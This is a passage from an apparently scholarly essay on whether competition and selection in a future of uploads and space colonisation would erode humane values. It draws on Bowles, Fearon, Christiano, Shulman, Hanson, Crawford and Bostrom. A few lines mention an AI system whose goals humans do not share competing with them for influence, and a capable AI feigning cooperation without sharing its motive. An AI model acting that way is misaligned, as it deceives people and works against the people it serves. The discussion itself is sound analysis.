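The biologist Richard Alexander gives a higher figure in *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society*. He writes that most anthropologists now accept that 20 to 30% of men in pre-industrial societies were killed by other people. This need not contradict Bowles, because Alexander's figure covers only men, includes murders within the group, and isn't limited to hunter-gatherers. Alexander also cites estimates of 50 million to 160 million deaths from war and genocide in the twentieth century.

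Researchers still disagree about how far back war goes. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, ranks its role in human evolution among the most contentious topics in the field. Those who think war is ancient point to chimpanzees, which kill members of neighbouring groups, while those who think it is recent point to bonobos, which are as closely related to us and have not been seen to do so. Both sides also argue from recent hunter-gatherers, whose lives may differ from those of people 50,000 years ago. Bowles's archaeological evidence partly avoids this problem, but nearly all of it comes from the last 16,000 years.

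There is some evidence that scarcity makes people more violent. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, report that natural disasters and periodic shortages are the most important correlates of war among forager groups. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* adds that archaeological signs of war increase in times of environmental stress. But these findings concern sudden or recurring shortages. In a Malthusian equilibrium, people are poor but may know fairly well what next year's harvest will bring. A village that has been poor for ten generations can carry on as before, while a band whose waterhole has dried up has to move onto someone else's land. The evidence is therefore a better reason to fear unstable supplies than low incomes.

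England's history also suggests that violence can fall while a society stays poor. Historians working from coroners' and court records estimate that the English homicide rate was about 20 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century and about 2 by 1800. The medieval figure is rough, partly because nobody counted the population and partly because many wounds that a surgeon could treat today were fatal then. But bad records can't explain a tenfold fall, and by Clark's reckoning England was still a Malthusian economy while it happened. Even the fourteenth-century rate, 0.02% a year, would have to be almost fifty times higher to match the killing in the first row.

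The Sentience Institute lists the decline of violence among the evidence for historical progress and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nautilus notes that Pinker gives much of the credit to the state. When a government punishes violence, people have less reason to strike first or take revenge. If that is right, violence in a crowded future would depend heavily on whether anyone could enforce the law, as well as on the food supply.

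### Kindness that evolved through war

A warlike future might still have kind people in it. Bowles investigated whether war could have helped altruism evolve by destroying groups that had too little of it. Suppose brave and generous people risk their lives for their group. They leave fewer descendants than the cowards they protect. But a group with many altruists wins more wars and takes over the losers' land, so altruism may still spread overall.

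In his model, a group faces a contest with probability *k* in each generation. The loser dies out and the winner doubles in size and splits in two. Let *w* be how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, and let *F* be the share of genetic variation that lies between groups instead of within them. When groups are large, altruism spreads if its cost to the altruist, as a fraction of her expected offspring, is less than

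2*kw* × *F*/(1 − *F*).

The first part is the benefit to the group, and the second measures how far altruists are concentrated in the same groups. If every group had the same share of altruists, *F* would be zero and the winners would be no more altruistic than the losers, so war would not make altruism more common.

Suppose *k* is 0.28. Half of the groups that fight die out, so 14% of people die in war each generation, as in Bowles's data. Let *w* be 1, so that a group with 60% altruists has a 60% chance of beating a group with 50%. If *F* is 0.05, altruism can spread as long as it reduces an individual's number of offspring by less than about 3%. The 1% disadvantage in the earlier example is below that limit.

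Choi and Bowles asked where the wars came from. They simulated twenty groups of 26 members per generation and gave every individual two inherited traits. The first was whether it was an altruist, which helped the group at a loss to itself. The second was whether it was parochial and hostile to outsiders, or tolerant and able to gain from trading and sharing with tolerant outsiders. Only parochial altruists fought, because fighting required both hostility to outsiders and a willingness to risk death for the group.

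When two groups met on hostile terms, the chance of war equalled the difference between their shares of fighters, so a group with 50% fighters and a group with 30% had a 20% chance of war. War killed 14% of the fighters on each side. If the stronger side won, half of the losing group's survivors also died, and the winners' children took their places.

Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other. Altruists in a peaceful world lost out to selfish neighbours, and parochial people who would not fight merely lost the benefits of trade. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions and switched between them rarely and abruptly. In one, most people were tolerant and selfish, and hostilities were rare. In the other, most were parochial altruists, and war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation. That is less than a third of the rate that Choi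 and Bowles took from the historical evidence, so the model's result doesn't depend on an implausibly high death rate.

People who were both kind and tolerant never became common in Choi and Bowles's model, which is the most worrying result for anyone who cares about outsiders. But the result depends on the setting. Choi and Bowles found fewer parochial altruists, and fewer war deaths, when groups were larger or more people moved between them. They also deliberately left out other ways in which altruism might spread. The model's conditions are far from those of billions of people who constantly move and intermarry, but clans of identical uploads would be much closer to them. Nearly all the variation would lie between clans, so *F* would be close to 1, and selection could favour copies that were willing to die for their clan.

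Alexander suspected something similar of living humans. He wondered whether people use affection and loyalty within their groups partly to defeat other groups, and he called humans their own "principal hostile force of nature". He put much of this as questions. He mentions the large losses of life in the twentieth century, which aren't enough to answer those questions but do show that people devoted to their families and neighbours can take part in mass slaughter.

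Executions may have shaped human character too. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham observes that humans lose their tempers much less readily than chimpanzees but are very good at planned killing. He proposes that once our ancestors could use language to conspire, weaker men could together kill a bully at little risk to themselves. In his account, violent-tempered men left fewer descendants over some 300,000 years, and humans became tamer, much as dogs became tamer than wolves. He sees a sign of this in our faces and teeth, which are smaller than our ancestors' were. Many domesticated animals show the same change.

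Very few executions would have been enough to make hot-tempered people rare. If executions reduced their descendants by only a tenth of a percent per generation, the earlier arithmetic implies that the ratio of hot-tempered people to others would fall from 99:1 to 1:99 in about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. Such killings would hardly affect population size. But nobody knows how often ancient bands executed bullies, and smaller faces could have other causes, such as softer food. The hypothesis also predicts people who are peaceable at home but capable of organising an execution, so they might still enforce a law against unlicensed children.

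### Why would rivals fight over scarce resources?

Scarce land is not enough to explain a war between two hungry nations, because fighting destroys part of what both want. The political scientist James Fearon made this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each state. Any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both, so they should be able to agree on one. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range.

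Scarcity narrows the range relative to what is at stake. Suppose the land becomes worth $1,000, while war still costs each side $20. Fighting is now worth $480 to each side, so only divisions that give each side between $480 and $520 will keep the peace. If each side slightly overestimates its strength and thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, each will demand at least $530, and together they will demand more than the $1,000 available. With the original $100, the same overconfidence would make each side demand only $35, and they could still agree. Scarcity can therefore make peace more fragile, but rational rivals will fight only if something else also goes wrong, such as this overconfidence.

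Negotiations can fail because each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved and had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. If Russia had known this, it might have offered more in the negotiations. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

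Rivals may also be unable to make binding promises. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, or rely on retaliating after a betrayal, because the betrayal would kill him.

States are in this position when the side that attacks first has a large advantage. If the attacker in the $100 example has an 80% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $80 − $20 = $60 to either side, and no division can give both of them $60. If the attacker's chance is only 60%, an attack is worth $40, and an even split is safe because it gives each side $50. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace. European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when they had extreme ideas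 about the value of attacking first. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

Differences in birth rates could also create a commitment problem. In the earlier example, a group that starts with 1% of the world's people outnumbers everyone else after 184 years. The majority might be content to share the world on present terms, but fear that the group will demand most of the world once it is strong enough. The group's leaders can promise that their great-great-grandchildren will be moderate, but they can't make them keep the promise. Fearon argues that preventive war in general results from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power alone. Assadi applies both of Fearon's explanations, private information and commitment problems, to competition in the long-term future.

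A third possible explanation is that some things can't be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. Fearon found this less convincing, since one side can usually compensate the other, and Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. Indivisibility also has little to do with Malthusian scarcity, because land, food and energy are about as easy to divide as anything people fight over.

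Fearon's argument requires war to harm those who decide on it, and in a Malthusian economy it might not. In Clark's model, violence raises the survivors' incomes by leaving fewer people on the same land. A ruler who cared only about those incomes might count dead peasants as a gain. War might also do little harm to a ruler who could replace a lost soldier by copying another. Fearon mentions leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses, but deliberately leaves them out of his argument. War would still destroy crops and machines, so rulers would have something to gain by negotiating, but probably less than in a rich democracy whose voters have sons in the army.

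### Would colonies in space fight?

Moving into space would provide more room, at least for a while. The philosopher Phil Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that it could also lead to war on a scale that threatens human survival. People in different colonies would adapt to different surroundings, alter their own bodies and brains, and develop their own languages and religions. Eventually they would become separate species, unable to understand one another's motives and perhaps unsure whether the others were conscious. Each colony would arm itself out of fear, and its neighbours would mistake the weapons for preparations to attack.

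On Earth, a government can stop this spiral by punishing whoever strikes first. Torres thinks distance makes this impossible in space. The possible planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light years away, so a call for help from there would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to respond. Deterrence might fail too. A victim might not know which of billions of species to retaliate against, or an attack might leave nobody alive to retaliate. As in the gunslingers' problem, a peaceful colony could then attack only because it feared what a neighbour might do later.

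Ćirković replied that Torres had attributed human aggression to beings who might not have it. Aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and he expects minds that no longer reproduce biologically to lose them. But minds that copy themselves could still be subject to selection. Ćirković relies on this himself later in the paper, when he argues that agents who wanted to build as many spaceships as possible would defeat agents who wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, leave more progeny and fill the universe with their values. If selection can do that, it can also favour aggression wherever aggression helps agents leave more progeny.

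His argument about military practicalities is much better. An army that crosses interstellar space arrives after a long and expensive journey, far from its supplies, and meets defenders who know the area and can concentrate their forces. If the defenders are losing, they can destroy whatever the attackers came to take. Fanatics could spread their ideology far more cheaply by radio. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and would take at least ten million years to work. In Fearon's terms, these are reasons to expect war to be costly and a first strike to bring little advantage, which both make peaceful bargains easier to find.

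These arguments don't rule out every danger. Torres's argument requires weapons that can destroy a colony, not a galaxy, and a colony that only wanted to eliminate a future threat wouldn't care if the defenders burned their own resources. Whether an attacker could destroy a colony by surprise depends on technology that nobody can assess today.

Ćirković adds that anyone who wants more resources could go to one of the Galaxy's billions of undefended stars. This would remove much of the motive for war while unclaimed stars were within reach. But steady population growth would eventually outpace even the fastest expansion. Colonies in the long-settled interior would have neighbours on every side, and the nearest free star might be thousands of years away.

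The philosopher John Danaher's simpler objection, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), is that people fight when they want the same things and see each other as a threat, so colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing, and suggests that a crowded Earth may be more dangerous. He also points out that Torres's premises show at most that nobody could guarantee peace in space, not that war is likely.

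Danaher's point holds best for colonies that are far apart. Two settlements around the same star could be close enough to compete for its energy, but signals between them would take only minutes or hours, so they could also negotiate and perhaps share a government. Torres's argument is most plausible at distances where weapons can arrive but police cannot arrive in time. Even there, distrust would cause the wars, which could break out between colonies with plenty of room. Destroying a distant colony would not relieve crowding in a full system unless the attacker could also move people there faster than new ones were born.

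## Could humane agents win in open competition?

According to premise 4, humane conduct reduces reproduction. In some of the models described earlier, it need not, because the reproductive benefits of kindness can make up for its disadvantages. The computer scientist Paul Christiano replies differently in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), arguing that someone who cares about others can compete just as a selfish agent would for as long as the competition lasts, and use the winnings to help others afterwards.

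### Why selection might favour patience

Christiano argues that very different long-term aims call for much the same behaviour now. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both have to survive, gather resources and defend them. If she spent everything on her neighbours' happiness while he expanded unchecked, she would end up with no influence over what the universe contained. So she has good reason to expand as fast as he does, or to join with others to stop him, and to leave the happy people until later. If she expands as he does, selection will not favour his values over hers, because the two behave alike.

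Selection does act on how soon agents spend what they have. Imagine three families with equal fortunes and equal returns on their investments. The first cares only about getting richer. The second gives 1% of its fortune to hospitals every year. The third also wants to build hospitals, but plans to give nothing for 500 years and then spend everything. Just before the third family spends its fortune, it is exactly as rich as the first, while the second has less than 1% as much, only because it gave earlier.

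Christiano finds the same pattern in family size and politics. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, and may use their political influence to shape the next century's government rather than to win today's disputes. He concludes that "what natural selection selects for is patience". On this view, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then, and preferences about one's own life will have died out.

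Competition would also select against most of what people now call kindness. Sitting up with a sick neighbour uses up resources that could have been invested, just as buying a yacht does. While the third family invests for five centuries, patients go without the hospitals it could have built. On Christiano's argument, the aim of helping others can survive, but anyone who acts on it before the competition is over falls behind.

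He is hopeful about the long-term preferences that would remain, which he expects to resemble people's stated moral views. He guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences would be worse than one shaped by his own, perhaps by a factor of ten but probably not by a thousand. He admits that he knows mostly academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

Christiano also thinks that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because people who pursue their own interests have little reason to create large, happy populations. If so, it would be less of a disaster for altruists to be outnumbered than Bostrom supposes. Christiano's argument assumes that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, a view many people don't share.

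### Why animals and institutions fell short

If selection favours far-sighted agents, history ought to have produced more of them. Christiano's explanation is that two conditions have been missing.

One relevant ability is planning backwards from a distant goal. A squirrel buries nuts without thinking about the coming winter. Evolution couldn't build animals that gathered resources for a distant purpose, so it built animals with urges to gather and to breed. Christiano sees something similar in organisations, where those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means find it hard to expand without compromising their values.

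The other missing condition is a reliable way to pass values on. Parents can't make their children share their concerns, and Christiano calls children "very lossy copies". A charitable foundation can't copy its founder either, so it has to hire staff, whose values gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. If each generation of staff kept 90% of the founder's purposes, only about a third would be left after ten generations. Selection can't do much to spread patience, however useful it might be, when descendants so often fail to inherit it.

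Christiano expects machine intelligence to meet both conditions, because its makers could give it explicit long-term goals and copy those goals into its successors. His forecast concerns agents unlike any that have existed so far, so past competition is weak evidence for or against it.

### A race that burns what it captures

Saving resources for later is pointless if none will be left. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise space in which the competitors might use up most of the resources they are competing for.

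In the model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that arrives safely grows into a colony, which uses the oasis's resources to launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever gets there first. He also assumes that colonies differ in their strategies, act independently, and have been spreading long enough for selection to take effect. Whatever the original colonists wanted, the colonists at the leading edge will then be those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, because the others have fallen behind.

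Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds and, on average, one in *A* survives the journey, so that it founds *N*/*A* new colonies. If it launches a million seeds and one in 500,000 survives, it founds two. Its descendants could fly faster or leave sooner, lose more seeds on the way, and still maintain their numbers while pulling ahead of everyone else to become the new leading edge. Others could then overtake them in the same way until *N*/*A* fell to one, when on average only one of the million seeds launched by each colony at the leading edge would survive.

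Colonists would also give up a great deal for tougher seeds. If the danger per light year is constant, a seed's chance of survival falls exponentially with distance. Halving the danger then turns a chance of one in a trillion into one in a million, and halving it again makes it one in a thousand. Hanson therefore calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth no more than a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

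In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson compared the region behind such a race to the path of a wildfire, where the easy kindling has burned to ash but the slow-burning trunks still stand. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, which is a much weaker claim than his prediction that evolved descendants will value descendants above all.

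### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to this picture in 2012 with an argument that Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, describes as similar to Christiano's. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

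Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as their rivals, because they could also travel at nearly the greatest possible speed and wait to create good lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within range. Until then, their probes would only have to carry instructions for creating those lives.

Those instructions would weigh very little. A probe that can build copies of itself at a distant star already needs an enormous library of science, engineering and maps. Shulman supposes that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to the data, and that the data might be a small part of a probe made mostly of engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. The instructions might then slow the journey by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days after the Locusts,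 a shorter delay than a detour around a dust cloud would cause.

Even a handicap of one part in a trillion would be decisive in a universe with unlimited room. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light years apart. After a trillion trillion light years, the slower one would be a trillion light years behind, and the faster one would have surrounded it and taken nearly everything. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster. Shulman says that only galaxies within a few billion light years can ever be reached. The Eudaimonians would fall ten light years behind only after travelling ten trillion light years, and the race would have ended long before then.

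The earlier formula for selection gives a similar answer. If the instructions reduced a probe's descendants by one trillionth in each generation, probes carrying them would take about nine trillion generations to fall from a 99:1 majority to a 1:99 minority. Probes that stopped every five light years would have only about two billion generations in ten billion light years.

Early on, when a small gain in speed could win many new stars, the Eudaimonians would still have to dismantle solar systems for fuel, as the Locusts did. As the reachable universe filled up, they would have less to gain from speed, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. Shulman's reply therefore suggests that humane colonists could keep a large share of whatever was left, though the race could still be wasteful.

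Nobody has designed such a probe, so Shulman's figures are only illustrations. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the result. If the handicap were one part in a billion, the Eudaimonians would still end up only ten light years behind.

Hanson partly agrees. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he notes that colonists could stay competitive at the frontier for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of resources at oases far behind it. A few settlers left at each star could turn a dead region into a "lively and full" one. Because selection acts only weakly on these settlers, Hanson thinks their way of life might depend on accidents of how their ancestors encoded their behaviour. Their settlements could therefore be humane, but they could equally be bleak or cruel.

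### Can values be copied without error?

Christiano's and Shulman's arguments both require values to survive being copied a very large number of times. Biological reproduction introduces errors in every generation, but a computer can store several copies of its instructions and compare them. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy independently has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks. The probe restores each bit by majority vote, so it gets a bit wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted between the same two checks. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion.

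Exact copying preserves humane values, along with everyone else's, if Shulman is right that humane agents' competitive disadvantage is negligible. If the disadvantage is larger, exact copying makes humane values disappear faster, because it removes the protection that imperfect inheritance gives to a disadvantaged type.

Error correction preserves only the text of an instruction, and the mind that reads the text may change. A colonist ordered to create good lives may understand "good" or "life" quite differently after a million years of learning. The same problem arises when a mind redesigns itself to become more intelligent. It has to express its old goals in new concepts, and comparing bits can't show whether the translation was faithful. A mind assembled from modules, like those in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers, might consist entirely of perfectly copied modules and still have aims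 that none of the original minds had.

Selection could then favour some of these changes. In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an agent who seeks power as a means may come to value it for its own sake, and that this could be a competitive advantage. Agents who don't mind what their successors value also save the resources that others spend on keeping values fixed.

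Shulman mentions a way to avoid some of this. The probes could carry a simple order to obey further instructions sent from behind the frontier. People at home could then keep learning and change their minds after the launch. But the outcome would depend on who controlled the transmitter millions of years later.

### What humane agents might refuse to do

In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson said that the strategy would work for colonists who controlled a large part of the frontier, but that it required "a lot of foresight and self-control". They would have to compete as hard as anyone for ages and then stop at the right moment. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good answer for machines with fixed instructions, but it is less convincing for a society of people who can revise their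 plans, because those who had lived by expansion for a million years might see no reason to stop.

A civilisation may also be able to copy a rival's strategy without wanting to. Suppose two civilisations each hold 100 stars and compete for another 200, which they will split in proportion to how many of their old stars each burns. If both want stars to live around, each does best to burn 50, and each ends up with 150. If they had agreed to burn none and split the new stars equally, each would have 200.

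Now suppose one of them is a Locust civilisation that burns all of its 100. The humane civilisation could do the same, and would finish with 100 stars. It does better to burn about 41. It then keeps 59 of its old stars and wins 59 new ones, for a total of about 117. But the Locusts take the other 141 new stars. They gain ground because they don't mind losing what they burn, whereas anyone who wants to use the stars does mind. (If further races were still to come, the humane civilisation would have reason to burn more, and the gap would narrow.)

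Carlsmith uses this difference to separate two problems that he thinks writers often treat as one. When both sides dislike the waste, they have a reason to agree to stop. Locusts want the burning itself, so no bargain could persuade them to end it. He leaves open how much Locusts would gain from the burning, since that depends on the physics of space travel. If a small part of a star's energy can send probes out at close to the maximum speed, they would gain very little by burning the rest. It is also unclear where Locusts would come from, since few people now want to consume resources for its own sake. Carlsmith worries that competition might gradually produce such values, or that somebody might build agents that have them.

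Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if one group has a strategy for gaining long-run influence, a group of the same size with different aims can use a similar one. He took the idea from an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. If humans hold 99% of resources and an AI system with goals they don't share holds 1%, the humans can divide into 99 groups, each as large and capable as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 competitors should expect 1% of the future.

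Christiano then listed eleven ways this could fail. A small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and people who wanted the world to survive couldn't credibly make the same threat. Reckless agents could use productive but dangerous methods that cautious ones would avoid. Simple ideologies might be easier to spread than subtle values. People who want to protect living humans have to keep them safe from plagues and ruined ecosystems, which a rival who doesn't care about humans can threaten to cause. Carlsmith adds that good agents may refuse to lie, exploit or tyrannise even when doing so would help them win.

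Most people also want to enjoy some of their resources now. In Christiano's example, the humans spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the future and the AI spends all of its own, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time loss, since the tenth that humans invest can then grow as fast as the AI's share. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the potential value of the universe. The size of the loss would depend on how much people choose to save, which the example only assumes. Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point.

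One of Shulman's readers objected that colonists might have to put everything they captured into weapons just to keep it. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large, and that colonists who couldn't hold a star for trillions of years could still use its energy quickly, before anyone came to take it. In his chapter, Hanson assumes that conquering a settled oasis takes more resources than it yields, but allows that weapons able to destroy one from a distance might take few resources to build. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender. One commenter on his talk put the chance that it does at about 80%. If it doesn't, humane settlers might never reach a point where they could safely use what they had saved.

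### Patient fanatics

Even if all these problems can be solved, an agent can be patient without being kind. Someone who wants one race or religion to rule the universe forever may care about the distant future as much as any altruist does and be just as willing to wait.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, built this objection into a model of how groups with different values spread, either by having children or by winning converts. He used the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share grows at a rate equal to its own propagation rate minus the population's average. Patient altruists started as 1% of the population, and everyone else cared mainly about the near term. When the altruists' propagation rate was 1.5 and the others' was 1, the altruists reached about 10% of the population after five units of time and 60%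 after ten, which is the outcome Christiano expects.

Crawford then added a group of fanatics, who began as 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Patient altruists | Patient fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | less than 0.01% |

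The altruists do well at first because nearly all their rivals are impatient. Once the impatient majority has shrunk, the altruists compete mainly with the fanatics and lose.

This result follows from the higher rate that Crawford gave the fanatics. He concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow altruists indefinitely, but he finds it just as implausible that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatics do well in times of fear, when a simple creed and a strong group identity attract people, and they have fewer scruples about seizing power. Altruists may hesitate to act drastically because they worry about unforeseen harm and about whether their values are right. But they may also judge evidence better and find it easier to compromise. Steady growth can also beat occasional bursts. In another of Crawford's examples, altruists spread at a constant rate of 1.5 and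 outgrow ten fanatical groups that take turns spreading at a rate of 2 but otherwise spread at 0.8.

The altruists start out five times as numerous as the fanatics. If both spread at 1.5, that ratio doesn't change, so the altruists end up with five sixths of the population and the fanatics with one sixth. Selection for patience alone would remove the impatient without changing the proportions among the patient.

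Tomasik doubts that an advantage for patient agents would even eliminate selfish ones, because people who expect to live for billions of years have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Corporations, armies and rich individuals already plan over shorter periods, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help altruists displace them. He accepts that some far-sighted altruists could remain competitive, but he expects them to be a minority, as they are among powerful people today. He also expects competition to eliminate much of the altruism that rests on emotion. He is suspicious of any theoretical argument for a dramatic change, since an equally convincing argument for the opposite is often easy to construct.

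Tomasik also distinguishes reciprocal help from compassion for those who have nothing to offer. He expects powerful agents to go on cooperating with each other, because it makes them more successful, but he isn't sure that anyone will still care about animals or other powerless minds. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced human values to the Malthusian competition that shaped our ancestors, which gives some reason to hope that competition could produce similar values again. But a commenter on the forum post *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argued that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when cooperation, curiosity or play would be useful and imitate them, without having friendship or any similar motive of its own.

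Christiano's argument doesn't depend on friendship being useful, which is its main advantage over the claim that kindness helps agents compete. A patient altruist can keep an aim that brings no competitive benefit, provided that holding it is almost no disadvantage and that it eventually becomes safe to act on. But a patient tyrant can do the same, so where these conditions hold, the future depends less on selection than on which long-term aims people have, and how much they own, when exact copying begins.

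## Could institutions or agreements stop the process?

Patient altruists have to keep up with their rivals until the competition ends or becomes safe to ignore, and that time may never come. Bostrom asks whether people could end the competition deliberately. He sees no reason to defer to evolution. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than we are, but that wouldn't make the outcome good. If the default course is bad, he thinks people could either prevent fitness-maximising agents from arising or change what selection favours, so that eudaemonic agents become the fittest type in at least part of the world.

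### Why prevention would not be enough

Random copying errors would be fairly easy to prevent. Bostrom suggests that software could use error correction, parents could screen embryos, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break the machine.

But new types can arise without any error, as when someone combines mental modules, redesigns her own mind, grows up, or comes across a persuasive idea. To prevent all of this, a society might have to ban personal experiment and never reorganise itself. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

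Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves if they could, and give up leisure to make more. Their copies would multiply even if no new fitness-maximiser ever appeared. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population, so he gives prevention only a supporting role, which could include a ban on building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

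### Taxes, subsidies and the limits of markets

Laws and customs partly determine which agents are fit. A tax on land, free schooling and a ban on duelling all affect who can raise children, and Bostrom suggests using such rules deliberately to influence fitness. The simplest rule would be a ban on outsourcing parts of the mind, but it would be expensive, because in his scenario specialised modules do many jobs best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. People would then outsource only where it brought the largest gains, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

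A tax on the outsourcers can keep the eudaemonic agents' share of wealth from shrinking, and the rate needed is much lower when that share is small. Suppose the outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% a year, while that of eudaemonic agents grows by 3% because they spend the other 2% on music and friends. If each type owns half of all wealth, the government can take 1% of the outsourcers' wealth each year and give it to the eudaemonic agents, and both will grow at 4%. If eudaemonic agents own only a tenth, a tax of 0.2% is enough. The outsourcers have nine times as much wealth, so the tax adds 1.8% to the eudaemonic agents' wealth, and both types grow at 4.8%.

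Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate every other type of agent. Many would be harmless, and some would be as useful to eudaemonic agents as other species are to us. He cares mainly about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold. If robots reduced eudaemonic agents' share of the economy from a half to a tenth but made the economy ten times as large, eudaemonic agents would have twice as much as before.

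People who value a eudaemonic life can spend their own money on it, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough without a tax. One is that powerful fitness-maximisers might seize other people's property or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Even perfect courts would not protect the parts of space that nobody owns yet.

Another problem is that eudaemonic agents might become fitness-maximisers, or have children who do. If this happens to a few in each generation, the eudaemonic population shrinks unless at least as many agents change in the other direction. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial remedy. Before altering her mind, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the power to reverse the change if it turned out to be one she would have rejected beforehand.

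His third reason is the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to make sure that eudaemonic life survives, and a conservation fund could do it for $50 million. If everybody gave $50, the fund would succeed for half of what they were willing to pay. But one person's $50 makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds, and she benefits from its success whether or not she contributes. If everybody therefore gives nothing, eudaemonic life disappears.

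### Why one country might fall behind

A country that taxes its most productive residents grows more slowly than one that doesn't. In the example above, a country that protects a tenth of its wealth grows at 4.8% a year. A rival that started equally rich and grew at 5% would be twice as rich after about 360 years. If the country protected half its wealth and grew at 4%, this would take about 70 years.

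Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear at the level of states. States that cared only about production would displace those that protected eudaemonic agents, or force them to give up their policies. A government that saw this coming might cut its subsidies for these agents long before any rival threatened it. In a world of uploads, the damage to them could come early even if no government anticipated the competition.

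This argument depends on the richer state eventually acquiring the poorer one's resources. But Luxembourg has long survived beside much larger neighbours. Whether small states can survive depends on how easily a strong neighbour can conquer a weak one, which Bostrom doesn't examine in detail. A protected minority might also make a country richer by inventing more or quarrelling less, but he rules this out by stipulating that the protection reduces output.

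Bostrom considers what would happen if everyone fought over resources. Alliances would form and shift for many reasons, so eudaemonic agents would not all be on one side. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate good terms with the eventual winners and be safe from then on. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

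### What could count as a singleton?

Bostrom (2005) argues in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a lasting alliance of great powers, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. Under any of these, people could still differ and pursue their own goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

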